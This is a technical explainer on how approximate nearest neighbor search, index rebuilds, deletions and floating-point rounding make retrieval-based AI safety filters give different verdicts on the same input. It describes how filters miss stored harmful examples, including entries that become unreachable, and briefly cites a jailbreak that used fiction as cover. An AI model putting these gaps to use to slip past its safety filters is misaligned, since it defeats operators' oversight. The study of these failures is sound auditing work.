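# How Nondeterminism in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Makes Safety Filters Change Their Verdicts

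## Safety filters that decide by looking up similar examples

A safety filter is a program that screens prompts, social media posts or the outputs of an AI model and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Most learned filters encode what they learned about harmful content in a model's fixed weights. A retrieval-grounded filter instead searches a reference library for each input, and its verdict depends on what the search returns. The library may contain labeled examples, past moderation cases or policy texts. Operators like this design because they can correct the filter by editing the library. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter built at Meta in which such edits take effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model typically takes days to weeks.

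The design also makes verdicts harder to repeat. Many vector libraries use approximate nearest neighbor (ANN) search, which saves time by inspecting only part of the stored data and so may miss some of the closest items. The items it misses can change when the index is rebuilt or when the search runs on different hardware or in a different software package, even if the input and the stored examples stay the same. This can cause a flip, which is a different verdict on the same input when only the condition under study has changed. The filter may then block a post on Tuesday that it allowed on Monday, and an auditor who reruns a disputed decision may not be able to reproduce it.

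### From the prompt to the neighbor list

When a user sends a prompt to a chatbot with such a filter in front of it, an embedding model first turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred or a few thousand). Similar texts get embeddings that are close together. The library already holds an embedding for each of its entries. The filter compares the prompt's embedding with the stored ones and produces a neighbor list, the ordered items that the search returns. A decision rule then converts the list into a verdict.

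The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector $q$ and a stored vector $v$ it is

$$\cos(q,v)=\frac{q\cdot v}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Some systems use straight-line (L2) distance. For vectors of length 1 the choice makes no difference to the ranking, because $\lVert q-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(q,v)$. For vectors of unequal length the two measures can order the same library differently.

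Exact search compares the query with every stored vector and always finds the true nearest neighbors under the computed distances. Approximate search compares the query with only some of the vectors. One common method sorts the vectors into groups in advance and, at query time, searches only the group whose center is nearest to the query. The standard quality measure is recall@k, the share of the true k nearest neighbors that the search returns.

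A library of five vectors is enough to show the effect. In this example, the query points along 0°, and the index has two groups, with centers near 23° and −43°.

| Stored item | Label | Angle from query | Cosine similarity | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 10° | 0.985 | 1 |
| B | safe | 20° | 0.940 | 1 |
| C | harmful | −25° | 0.906 | 2 |
| D | safe | 40° | 0.766 | 1 |
| E | safe | −60° | 0.500 | 2 |

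The three true nearest neighbors are A, B and C. The approximate search opens only group 1, because that group's center is closer to the query, and returns A, B and D. It finds two of the three true neighbors, so recall@3 is 2/3. It misses C, which is clearly closer than D, because C is in a group it never opened. Whether the miss changes the filter's verdict depends on the decision rule.

### Three decision rules

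**Block when any stored harmful example is similar enough.** The filter takes the highest similarity between the input and any harmful entry and compares it with a threshold. In the five-vector example, both searches find A, the closest harmful item, so the filter blocks at any threshold up to 0.985 with either search. The only error an approximate search can cause here is letting harmful content through, and this happens only when it misses every harmful entry above the threshold.

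*Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as the first stage of a defense for AI agents, programs that plan and call software tools on a user's behalf. The system keeps four collections of attack patterns, one for each stage of an agent's work: the user's query, the plan, the action and the observation returned by a tool. When the agent detects a risk, the filter embeds the suspicious material and looks up the closest stored attack. If the similarity is above the threshold, the filter returns a result immediately. Otherwise, it retrieves the most similar cases and passes them to a language model for closer analysis. In one logged run, a prompt used a fictional dystopia as cover for a request to weaken an encryption algorithm. Its best match scored 0.6015, too low for an immediate result, so the language model compared the request with the retrieved patterns and judged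 it probably harmful. A missed neighbor in such a system can therefore change whether the language model reviews the material, as well as the verdict.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) softens the rule a little. Its filter against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) computes a score from the three most similar stored jailbreak prompts. A second tool then compares the prompts that pass with written summaries of known attack strategies.

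**The k nearest labeled examples vote.** This rule needs safe examples as well as harmful ones. In the five-vector example, a plain majority vote gives different verdicts under exact and approximate search. Exact search returns two harmful items and one safe item, so the filter blocks, but the approximate search returns one harmful item and two safe ones, so the filter allows.

Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, introduced a filter of this kind that requires no training. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out its arithmetic in full. The reference library holds 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. The filter runs the input through a language model and reads out the hidden state, the model's internal vector, at the last token of the text. It does so at nine layers spaced evenly through the model. At each layer it rescales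 the vector with the library's mean and standard deviation, computes the cosine distance $d_i = 1-\cos$ to all 100 entries, and keeps the 13 nearest. Those 13 vote with weights inversely proportional to their distance:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_{13}(x)} y_i/d_i}{\sum_{i\in N_{13}(x)} 1/d_i}$$

Here $N_{13}(x)$ is the set of 13 neighbors, and $y_i$ is 1 for a rejected example and 0 for an allowed one. The score runs from 0 to 1. The filter averages the nine layer scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes well.

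Distance weighting can keep the verdict unchanged when a missed neighbor would flip a plain vote. For the five vectors with three neighbors, the formula gives 0.82 for the exact list and 0.76 for the approximate one. Both scores are well above 0.5 because A is so close to the query that it outweighs the other neighbors. This also makes the score depend heavily on one or two very close entries, so missing A would matter far more than missing C.

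kNNGuard has a second branch, which applies the same vote to embeddings from a small sentence encoder. The final step compares how far each branch's score lies from 0.5. If one branch is further out by more than 0.1, its score stands alone; otherwise the filter blends the two in proportion to those distances. This creates a jump. With the first branch at 0.80, a drop in the second branch from 0.31 to 0.29 moves the combined score from 0.80 to about 0.59. A filter set to block at 0.7 would change its verdict on a shift of 0.02 in one input.

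The largest voting filter described here is CaseLaw, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built it to moderate posts that contain text, images, video and audio, and describe it in *Case as Judge*. A model called NoteCap first writes a structured description of the post, keeping the phrases that make it risky. An encoder embeds the description, and an approximate search retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes only if the new post reaches it. Cases whose risk is implied have higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches. The label with the most votes wins, and mean similarity breaks ties. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer. A changed neighbor list can therefore move a post between automatic and human decision, which a count of only allow and block verdicts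 would miss.

**A language model can classify the prompt using the retrieved examples.** Class-RAG, Meta's filter, has a library divided into safe and unsafe examples, each with a prompt, a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label. For every new prompt, the filter uses FAISS, an open-source similarity search package, to fetch the two nearest safe and the two nearest unsafe examples by L2 distance. It gives these four examples and their explanations to a version of Llama-3-8b that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The model outputs a single token, and the filter uses the probability of "unsafe" as the score.

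The filter always fetches two examples of each label, so a search error can't change how many examples carry each label, only which texts the model reads. Those texts have a large effect on the filter's performance. On I2P++, a set of image-generation prompts unlike the training data, the average area under the precision-recall curve (where 1 is perfect) was 0.303 with no examples, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight. When Chen and colleagues reversed all the labels in the library, most verdicts on safe prompts also reversed. No formula like the one for kNNGuard connects the neighbor list to the score, so the effect of a small change in the examples has to be measured.

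Retrieving the closest examples does not always help this kind of filter. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave past moderation decisions from the social network Bluesky to models that read text and images. The examples were either the ten moderated posts per label most similar to the post under review or ten typical posts per label that never changed. Most models did better with the fixed examples, and the retrieved ones led models to flag too many posts, particularly as rude. A filter with fixed examples does not search an index at run time, so index variation cannot affect it.

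### How large the libraries are, and when a library needs approximate search

The libraries in these systems range from 100 entries in kNNGuard to 40,000 in CaseLaw. Class-RAG's main library has 7,050 entries, 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe, and Chen and colleagues also tested supplementary libraries of 212 to 1,691 entries drawn from other datasets. Platforms hold far more material that could serve as precedent. For example, Majumdar and colleagues collected 11.9 million labels that Bluesky's moderation service had assigned between March and December 2025.

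A rough calculation shows what exact search costs at each size. It assumes embeddings of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each.

| Library | Entries | Multiplications per query | Memory to scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 100 | 0.1 million | 0.4 MB |
| Class-RAG | 7,050 | 7 million | 29 MB |
| CaseLaw | 40,000 | 41 million | 164 MB |
| One entry per Bluesky label | 11.9 million | 12 billion | 49 GB |

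An ordinary processor core can scan 164 MB in about ten to twenty milliseconds, and a graphics processor needs far less time. Both take much less time than a language model needs to read a post and write a description of it. Exact search is therefore fast enough for all three filters, and kNNGuard already uses it. CaseLaw does not, although its experiments ran on a server with 32 data-center GPUs. Class-RAG uses FAISS, which offers both exact and approximate indexes, so its search could be either.

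The last row is different because one core would take several seconds to scan 49 GB, and Bluesky's 1.14 billion posts over those ten months average about 43 a second. A platform could still run exact search by spreading the work over several machines or GPUs, but an approximate index would save a lot of money.

Designers have a reason to build large libraries, because adding cases can make a filter more accurate. Lu and colleagues varied the size of CaseLaw's library while holding the label proportions and the test posts fixed. The macro-F1 score, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the labels, rose from 64.0% with 1,000 cases to 72.3% with 5,000, 78.4% with 20,000 and 83.8% with 40,000. It had not levelled off at the largest size. The gain also depended on the variety of the cases. When near-duplicates made up three quarters of a 40,000-case library, the score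 fell to 69.5%, so careful selection can keep a library small enough for exact search.

Platforms can search image-hash databases exactly, even those with millions of entries, to recognize known illegal or banned images. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses an image. Meta's open-source PDQ hash has 256 bits, and matching follows the first decision rule, so two images match if their hashes differ in no more than a set number of bits, commonly 31. Ten million such hashes take up only 320 MB, so an exact scan is practical. A faster method also finds every match. It splits each hash into 16 blocks of 16 bits and looks up each block, together with its one-bit variants. If two hashes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one block must differ in at most one bit, since two differences in every block would make 32. Meta's published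 matching code for PDQ has offered both a flat FAISS index, which scans everything, and a multi-hash index built on this block principle.

Small example libraries often end up with approximate search because a software package supplies it by default. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding rules to chatbots, matches each user message against example messages that the developer has written, usually a few dozen or a few hundred. In 2025 its documentation named Annoy as the default search package. Annoy is an approximate method that splits the vectors with a set of randomly built trees. Spider-Sense stores its attack patterns in ChromaDB, a vector database whose usual local index is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), which searches a layered graph of vectors. Developers who use these defaults with a small library add a source of variation to their filter without needing the extra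 speed.

### Four kinds of change

"The filter gave a different answer" can describe four situations, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

*Between repeated queries on one index.* When the same input is sent twice to the same index on the same machine, variation can begin before the search does. Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 posts through CaseLaw's pipeline five times with a frozen library, trying several models for the step that describes each post. With three general-purpose language models, the set of five nearest cases changed at least once for between 7.6% and 22.6% of posts, depending on the model and on whether the post was safe. With NoteCap, it changed for 0.0%. The encoder and library stayed the same, so the differences came from the wording of the descriptions, not from the index. The NoteCap result also suggests that this approximate index gave stable answers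 to identical queries, at least for the top five of the 16 cases that could vote. Overall accuracy changed little between runs. In the least stable condition, the standard deviation of recall on safe posts was about 0.7 percentage points across the five runs. That figure is not the flip rate, because errors on some posts can cancel corrections on others.

A verdict can change when an operator rebuilds the index from exactly the same entries. In the five-vector example, a rebuild that grouped the vectors differently could put C in the group that the search opens, which would change the majority vote from allow to block. Exact search avoids this because it has no groups or links to redraw.

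*Between platforms.* The entries and settings stay the same, but the filter runs on a different processor, package version or search library. The embedding may differ slightly, and two packages may build different structures from identical vectors. This happens when a company tests a filter on one type of machine and deploys it on another, or when an outside auditor tries to reproduce a verdict in a separate laboratory.

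The operator wants some verdicts to change over time as the library grows. Chang and colleagues let GuardrailAgent collect new jailbreak material on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and add prompts that its input check missed but its output check caught. That feedback raised an uninitialized system's average detection from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 adversarial prompts. CaseLaw adds new cases from its moderation logs at irregular intervals, once human reviewers agree with at least 95% of the labels in a sampled batch. Its moderators can also relabel existing cases when a policy changes. Relabeling doesn't change the embeddings, so a post can keep the same neighbors and still receive a new verdict, whereas a new case can displace one of those neighbors.

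In practice these changes arrive together. A weekly update may add examples, trigger a rebuild and install a new package version. If a post's verdict differs afterward, the operator cannot tell an intended correction from an unintended change in what the index returns unless the old example library, index and software version are still available to test one at a time.

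## How building and updating an index changes what it finds

An HNSW index is a graph in which each stored vector is a node and links join nearby nodes. A search follows the links toward the query. The links depend on random draws, the order in which the vectors were added and, in much of the software, how the processor scheduled the work. Two indexes of the same reference library can therefore have different links and return different neighbor lists.

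### How HNSW builds and searches its graph

Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, introduced the method. It stacks several graphs in layers and adds vectors one at a time. For each new vector it draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, which sets the highest layer the vector will occupy:

$$l=\left\lfloor \frac{-\ln U}{\ln M} \right\rfloor$$

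Here $M$ is the number of links a new vector makes in each layer. Every vector is in layer 0, and a vector also enters layer 1 if $U$ is at most $1/M$. With $M=16$, one vector in 16 reaches layer 1 and one in 256 reaches layer 2. A library of 40,000 cases, the size of CaseLaw's, would have about 2,500 cases in layer 1, 156 in layer 2 and 10 in layer 3. The links in the sparse upper layers are long, so a search can cross the library in a few steps.

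To place the new vector, the algorithm starts at the entry point, a fixed node in the top layer. In each layer above $l$, it keeps moving to the linked node closest to the new vector until no link leads closer, then drops down a layer. From layer $l$ downward, it searches more widely, keeping a list of the best candidates found so far, commonly 100 to 200. It chooses up to $M$ of these and links them to the new vector in both directions. If a node now has too many links (usually more than $2M$ in the bottom layer), the algorithm removes some. If the new vector's top layer is higher than any before it, that vector becomes the entry point.

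A query follows nearly the same path. The search descends greedily to the bottom layer, where it keeps a list of candidates whose length, $ef$, the operator sets. It repeatedly takes the closest candidate whose links it has not yet followed, measures the distance from the query to each linked node, and keeps the best $ef$. It stops when the closest remaining candidate is farther from the query than the worst entry on the full list. None of these steps is random, so a finished graph returns the same list each time for the same query vector, provided the computed distances are the same.

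### Insertion order

A new vector can link only to vectors already in the graph, so the order of arrival affects which links exist. The five vectors from the earlier example show how this affects the neighbor list. The query is at 0°, A at 10°, B at 20°, C at −25°, D at 40° and E at −60°. Suppose all five fall in the bottom layer, each new vector makes one link, to the closest vector already present, and the search keeps a list of three.

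| Insertion order | Links | Entry point | Neighbor list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | B–A, C–A, D–B, E–C | A | A, B, C |
| D, E, C, B, A | E–D, C–E, B–D, A–B | D | A, B, D |

In the second graph the search starts at D and finds E and B. From B it reaches A, which pushes E off the list and leaves A, B and D. The only path to C runs through E. Because E is 60° from the query and the farthest entry on the list is only 40° away, the search stops without following E's links. A majority vote therefore blocks the prompt with the first graph and allows it with the second. A list of four would have kept E long enough for the search to reach C, which is why a larger $ef$ usually raises recall.

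Malkov and Yashunin noted that changing the order in which vectors are inserted slightly alters HNSW's performance. The effect can be larger on text. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo*, Martinico, Nardini and colleagues (2026) tested hnswlib, the reference implementation that the algorithm's inventors maintain. The package draws each vector's layer at random but inserts the vectors in the order the caller supplies. Martinico and colleagues built one index in file order and another in shuffled order. Shuffling raised recall@10 by an average of 0.12 percentage points on SIFT1M, a standard set of image descriptors, and 1.98 points on a collection of text embedded with a model called DRAGON. The gains on the text collection ranged from 3.71 points at $ef=25$ to 0.83 at $ef=520$.

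The two collections order their vectors differently. The text file keeps passages from the same document together, so consecutive vectors have a mean cosine similarity of 0.478, against 0.184 for random pairs. Consecutive SIFT1M vectors are no closer than random pairs. A safety filter's library of examples would resemble the text file if it were exported policy by policy, or with all the variants of one jailbreak in a row.

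Deliberately chosen insertion orders can reduce recall more. Inserting points in an order based on their local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbors grows with distance from a point, can lower HNSW's recall by as much as 12.8 percentage points. Indexing the categories of a real dataset in different orders can shift recall by up to 8 points. A moderation team that loads its hate-speech cases before its fraud cases has also ordered its index by category, probably without realizing that this can affect recall.

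Two graphs can have equal average recall but miss different neighbors. Suppose two builds each find 95% of the true 16 nearest cases. If they miss the same cases, their neighbor lists may be identical, but if their misses are independent, each true neighbor has a 9.5% chance of appearing in exactly one of the lists, or about 1.5 of the 16 on average. *A Comprehensive Survey and Experimental Comparison of Graph-Based Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2021) reports repeated trials of NSSG, a graph index that starts its searches at random nodes, in which the performance curves almost overlapped. The survey explains that some queries get good starting nodes and others bad ones, in a ratio that stays stable over a large batch. The averages are therefore weak evidence of whether a particular query, such as a blocked post, got the same neighbors twice.

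### Random choices in other indexes

The two-group index in the earlier example is a small inverted-file (IVF) index. The group centers in such an index usually come from k-means, which starts with randomly chosen centers, assigns each vector to the closest one, moves each center to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Different starting centers can produce different final groups, which is how a rebuild could move C into the group that the search opens.

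Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) assigns vectors to buckets by which side of several random planes they fall on. A random plane through the origin separates two vectors at angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/180°$. With eight planes, vector A in the example would share the query's bucket in about 63% of builds and C in about 30%. To miss fewer close vectors, practical systems search several hash tables or rank the hash codes by how many bits differ. Annoy builds trees that split the vectors with planes placed between sampled points, so the splits depend on which points are sampled. Using more trees makes it less likely that all of them separate a close pair.

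These draws come from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (2023) found that HNSW and another graph index, NSG, had fixed seeds written into their code, so the experimenters had to supply a new seed for every run to see any random variation. A developer who rebuilds such an index on a single thread, from an unchanged file and with the same software, should get the same graph without doing anything to ensure it.

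### Parallel construction

A fixed seed no longer determines the finished graph when several processor threads build it together. Martinico and colleagues describe the usual design, in which each free thread takes the next vector and locks prevent two threads from changing the same node's links at the same time. The finished graph depends on the order in which threads obtain the locks, and that order depends on timing, which varies with the load on the machine.

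A small delay during insertion can change which of the five vectors a search finds. Suppose A is already in the graph and two threads insert B and D at the same moment. D would normally link to B, but B is not yet available, so D links to A. C then links to A as well, giving A three links when it has room for only two. If A keeps its two closest neighbors, B and D, it drops its link to C. E arrives last and links to C. A search that starts at A can now reach only A, B and D, although the vectors arrived in the same order as in the first row of the table. HNSW also has a pruning rule that favors links in different directions, which would keep C here and drop D because D is closer to B than to A.

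Developers of several packages document the effect. RavenDB's documentation page *What Affects Vector Search Results* warns that a parallel build may produce a different graph even from the same data in the same order. To compensate, the database adds links between vectors that are being inserted at the same time, and its operators can limit the parallelism. A comment in *test parallel*, a test file for RcppHNSW, the R version of hnswlib, notes that an index built with more than one thread does not seem deterministic. The test uses a fixed seed and only 1,280 vectors of ten numbers each, so the problem can affect small collections too. The programming reference for Faiss lists a function that draws a random level for each new point and another that takes a set of locks while it adds links, so Faiss also combines repeatable draws with unrepeatable timing.

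Malkov and Yashunin reported that parallel construction had no measurable effect on index quality, and later evidence on average recall agrees. Martinico and colleagues compared hnswlib with their own package and found recall differences of 0.05 points on SIFT1M and 0.07 on the text collection, both within the spread of three independent hnswlib builds. An operator who monitors average recall would probably not notice that a parallel rebuild had changed some of the lists. Martinico and colleagues' package builds in parallel and still produces byte-identical indexes from a fixed seed.

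Copies of an index can also diverge when they receive the same rows at different times or in different batches. In *Getting different results for KNN query on replication nodes*, a user of the Manticore search engine described a cluster whose nodes held the same rows but returned different neighbors. The user had inserted the rows in batches of about 1,000, possibly through different nodes. After the user recreated the cluster and imported everything at once, the nodes returned the same results for the test queries. The user could not reproduce the fault or confirm its cause. If the user's account is right, a filter that spreads its traffic over such copies could give different verdicts on the same post within a second, even without a rebuild.

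### Deletions and unreachable entries

Moderators remove outdated examples and replace bad ones, but graph indexes handle these changes poorly. Each node stores its outgoing links but not its incoming ones, so when an operator deletes a vector, the software cannot easily find the links that lead to it. Many systems therefore only mark the vector as deleted and leave it in the graph. *MERIT* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search still follows links to the deleted vector and measures its distance. Unless the software filters the vector out early, it also takes up a place on the candidate list. If the list has a fixed length, the search is then less likely to reach the true neighbors.

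RavenDB works this way and typically handles an update as a deletion followed by an insertion. If a database handles every edit like that, correcting the label on a stored case could also move the case within the graph and change the neighbor lists of unrelated posts.

Reusing a deleted vector's slot saves space but can cut other vectors off from searches. In hnswlib's replacement procedure, each former neighbor of the deleted vector chooses new links from the other former neighbors, its own neighbors and the new vector, and may drop old links. If a dropped link was the last one leading to a vector, no search can reach that vector unless it is the entry point. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) calls such a vector, which has outgoing links but no incoming ones in any layer, an unreachable point.

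Xiao and colleagues repeatedly deleted a random 5% of the SIFT vectors and reinserted them. After about 3,000 rounds, 3% to 4% of the collection had become unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%, even though the index held the same data as at the start. Increasing $ef$ did not help, because no path led to the missing vectors. Three thousand rounds amount to about 150 replacements per vector, far more than most example libraries will ever undergo. The index deteriorated much faster on other data. On GIST, a set of one million image descriptors with 960 numbers each, 200 rounds of 10,000 replacements also left 3% to 4% unreachable, after only about two replacements per vector. On a larger ImageNet collection, the same number of replacements, fewer than one per vector, left 2% to 3% unreachable.

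A filter that blocks prompts close to stored harmful examples can't match a prompt to an unreachable entry, even though the entry still appears when an administrator lists the library's contents. If 3% of the entries in a library of 40,000 were unreachable, that would be 1,200 entries. An operator might add an example to stop a particular jailbreak and confirm that it works, only for an unrelated edit to make it unreachable months later. Nobody has measured how often this happens in a moderation library. Operators can check for it by searching for each stored vector and confirming that the search returns it.

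Xiao and colleagues offer two remedies. One is a repair procedure that relinks only nodes with links to and from the deleted vector. It ran two to four times as fast as hnswlib's and left fewer unreachable points. The other is a small backup index of the unreachable vectors, which the software searches alongside the main one. How much harm deletions do depends heavily on the repair method. When Wu and colleagues deleted half of SIFT1M under two existing methods, recall@10 fell from 0.996 to 0.988 with Wolverine but rose from 0.995 to 0.998 with IP-Vamana.

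Many systems postpone repairs and run them on a fixed schedule, for example when a list of pending deletions fills up. *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026) tested whether repairing when measured recall drops works better. It found no gain at an equal repair budget, and it withdrew an earlier positive result that came from a badly computed baseline. A scheduled repair changes links, so it can change neighbor lists even on a day when nobody has edited the library.

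### ReproRAG's identical rebuilds

HNSW search is approximate, but in a finished graph the entry point is fixed and the search has no random step, so approximation alone does not make its answers unstable. Build order can still make two graphs differ. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026), which proposes an exact alternative, attributes nondeterminism at query time to build order and the choice of entry point. For HNSW, this confuses differences between graphs with randomness in searching a single graph.

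The most direct test found no variation, even between builds of the same index. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang and Tallent (2025) present ReproRAG, a framework for measuring whether retrieval systems return the same documents from run to run. Their standard setup used 100,000 documents and 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages. They computed the embeddings once and stored them so that only the index could vary, then built each FAISS index five times and ran the same queries on each build. These included two exact indexes, an IVF index, two HNSW configurations and LSH. Every build of an index returned the same documents in the same order. Moving a finished index to a graphics processor for the search did not affect its repeatability.

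Wang and Tallent then divided the documents among four machines, each of which indexed its share. Each query went to all four, and one machine merged the results by distance. They assigned documents by hash, by consecutive blocks and by a seeded random draw, and every combination of index and assignment gave identical results from run to run. The design favored this outcome because each machine received the same documents every time, all four machines finished indexing before any search began, and a single process did the merging.

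Wang and Tallent conclude that approximate search is not a primary source of run-to-run randomness. Their experiments support this for FAISS in a controlled environment with fixed seeds and thread counts. ReproRAG can also take seeds from the clock, but Wang and Tallent attribute the perfect scores to fixed seeds. Two progress reports on the project, from the open-source program office at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC OSPO), make a broader claim. UCSC OSPO's *Mid-Term Report* (2025) describes FAISS as "remarkably reproducible out of the box" on a consistent hardware and software stack and credits its internal seed management. UCSC OSPO's *Final Report* (2025) repeats that the core algorithms "are not the problem."

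Seeds stored in the software explain much of this, and they help anyone who rebuilds a FAISS index from the same file on the same machine. But they may not fix the result of a parallel build, because threads can finish in a different order even when their number is fixed. ReproRAG also compares search results rather than links, so it would miss the difference between two slightly different graphs if they returned identical lists for all 1,000 test queries. Wang and Tallent did not shuffle the documents between builds or test other search packages.

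Such packages can behave differently. *Non-deterministic results from KnnVectorQuery?*, a bug report for the widely used search library Apache Lucene, describes nightly tests that gave slightly different vector search results on every run, even though they built the index on one thread with every setting chosen to make it repeatable. The developers marked the problem as fixed in version 9.1. An operator who had relied on general evidence about HNSW would have missed the problem, so it is worth rebuilding the filter's own index several times and comparing the result lists.

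### New entries displace old ones

ReproRAG found large changes in search results when the index grew. Wang and Tallent indexed about 7,920 documents, recorded the top 50 results for each of 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents without rebuilding the index, and ran the queries again.

| Index | Share of the old top 50 still present | Rank correlation of the documents in both lists |
|---|---|---|
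| HNSW | 79.3% | 1.000 |
| IVF | 80.6% | 1.000 |
| LSH | 80.4% | 1.000 |

For HNSW, the share ranged from 64% to 92% across queries. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, was 1 for every index, so the documents that stayed in the list kept their order. Wang and Tallent interpret this as displacement, in which new documents replace some of the top 50 without reordering the rest.

Exact search would give almost the same figures. The old documents make up 80% of the enlarged collection, so if the new ones resemble them, about 80% of the new top 50 should be old documents. Under exact search, all of those would have been in the old top 50 too. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about six percentage points between queries, which fits the observed range. The order stayed the same because the index sorts results by distance, and adding a document does not change the distance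 between a query and any other document. The test had no exact index for comparison, so it cannot show whether the approximate indexes added changes of their own, but nothing in the figures suggests that they did.

An operator who switches to exact search to stop verdicts from changing will therefore still see changes after each update. If CaseLaw's library grew by a quarter with cases similar to the existing ones, an average post would lose about three of its 16 neighbors under either exact or approximate search. Real additions are less evenly spread because operators tend to add examples where the filter has recently made mistakes. Posts near those mistakes are the most likely to get new neighbors. The operator wants verdicts to change there, but posts in the same region that were already classified correctly can get new neighbors too.

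## How floating-point arithmetic moves embeddings and distances

A filter can get a different neighbor list even when nobody has rebuilt or updated the index. Computers round after almost every arithmetic operation, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations, so the prompt's embedding and its distances to the stored vectors can change slightly from one computation to the next. Most of these changes are far too small to affect the neighbor list, but they matter when two stored entries are almost equally close to the query. The changes are much larger when the embedding model runs in 8-bit arithmetic.

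### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers this format can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of a calculation can then decide its result:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$

$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

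In exact arithmetic both lines equal 1, because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms doesn't change the sum. Floating-point addition is not associative. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with eight numbers that range in size from 0.0000000001 to 1 and whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different answers, all within $10^{-16}$ of zero.

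An embedding model does this kind of addition in every layer, where it multiplies vectors by matrices and each output number is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. The distance computation requires another sum for each stored vector it examines.

### What changes the order

Servers usually process texts in batches to keep the processor busy. With a large batch, each core of a graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and add up the partial results, which changes how the additions are grouped. Small batches can also use different hardware instructions, which add in a different order. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different numbers depending on how many other prompts arrived at the same time.

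Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation for nondeterminism, are almost never the cause when a language model is only producing output, because the routines it uses rarely let timing decide the order of addition. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave results identical to the last bit. An identical batch gets an identical answer, but the same prompt can get different answers because its sender doesn't control the rest of the batch.

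The number of threads can still change the results, because it affects how the software divides the work. In the PyTorch forum thread *Numerical error between batch and single instance computation*, a user processed items one at a time and in a batch on an ordinary processor, and found that the results differed by up to $3\times10^{-7}$. A reply suggested that the library used one thread for small jobs and several for large ones.

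Processors also differ in how many FP32 numbers they can add at once. A server chip with AVX-512 instructions can add 16, an older one with AVX2 can add 8, and the standard vector instructions on ARM chips add 4, so each keeps a different set of running totals. Some code also fuses a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice.

The number format sets the size of each rounding error. FP16 has 11 significant binary digits, as does TF32, a format that some GPUs use for matrix multiplication. BF16 has only 8, although it covers a much wider range of magnitudes than FP16.

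### How far the embedding moves

ReproRAG's tests covered the embedding step as well as the index. Wang, Tallent and colleagues ran three embedding models in four formats, with the software's determinism settings on and off, and repeated each configuration five times, reloading the model each time. Within each format, every run produced exactly the same vectors, whatever the settings. The settings may have had no effect because they control cuDNN, a GPU library used mainly for convolutions, which text embedding models rarely contain. The repeated runs used the same texts under the same conditions, so the result fits Thinking Machines Lab's account but does not show what happens on a busy server where the batches keep changing.

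Switching formats did move the vectors. The angles below assume embeddings of length 1.

| Format | Significant binary digits | L2 shift from FP32 | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 11 | 0.00041 | 0.023° |
| FP16 | 11 | 0.00057 | 0.033° |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.0063 | 0.36° |

If an operator embedded the library in FP32 and later switched the live filter to BF16 to save memory, each new query's embedding would point about a third of a degree away from its FP32 direction. Replacing the embedding model is a far bigger change. In an exact search of 5,000 documents, Wang, Tallent and colleagues found that pairs of models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results.

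Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, varied the batch size and the device to test how closely embedding the same texts again reproduces the stored vectors. In PyTorch, changing the batch size altered individual coordinates by up to about $10^{-7}$ in FP32, and by about $10^{-4}$ in FP16 on a GPU. ONNX Runtime, another package for running models, gave the same FP32 vectors at every batch size on one x86 machine, but an ARM machine gave coordinates that differed by up to $1.9\times10^{-7}$.

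The embedding model affected the size of the differences more than the brand of hardware did. The largest coordinate difference between a desktop's GPU and CPU was $4.3\times10^{-7}$ for MiniLM, a small model, and $1.0\times10^{-5}$ for the larger BGE-M3. The figures on an Apple laptop were similar, at $3.6\times10^{-7}$ and $5.6\times10^{-6}$ respectively.

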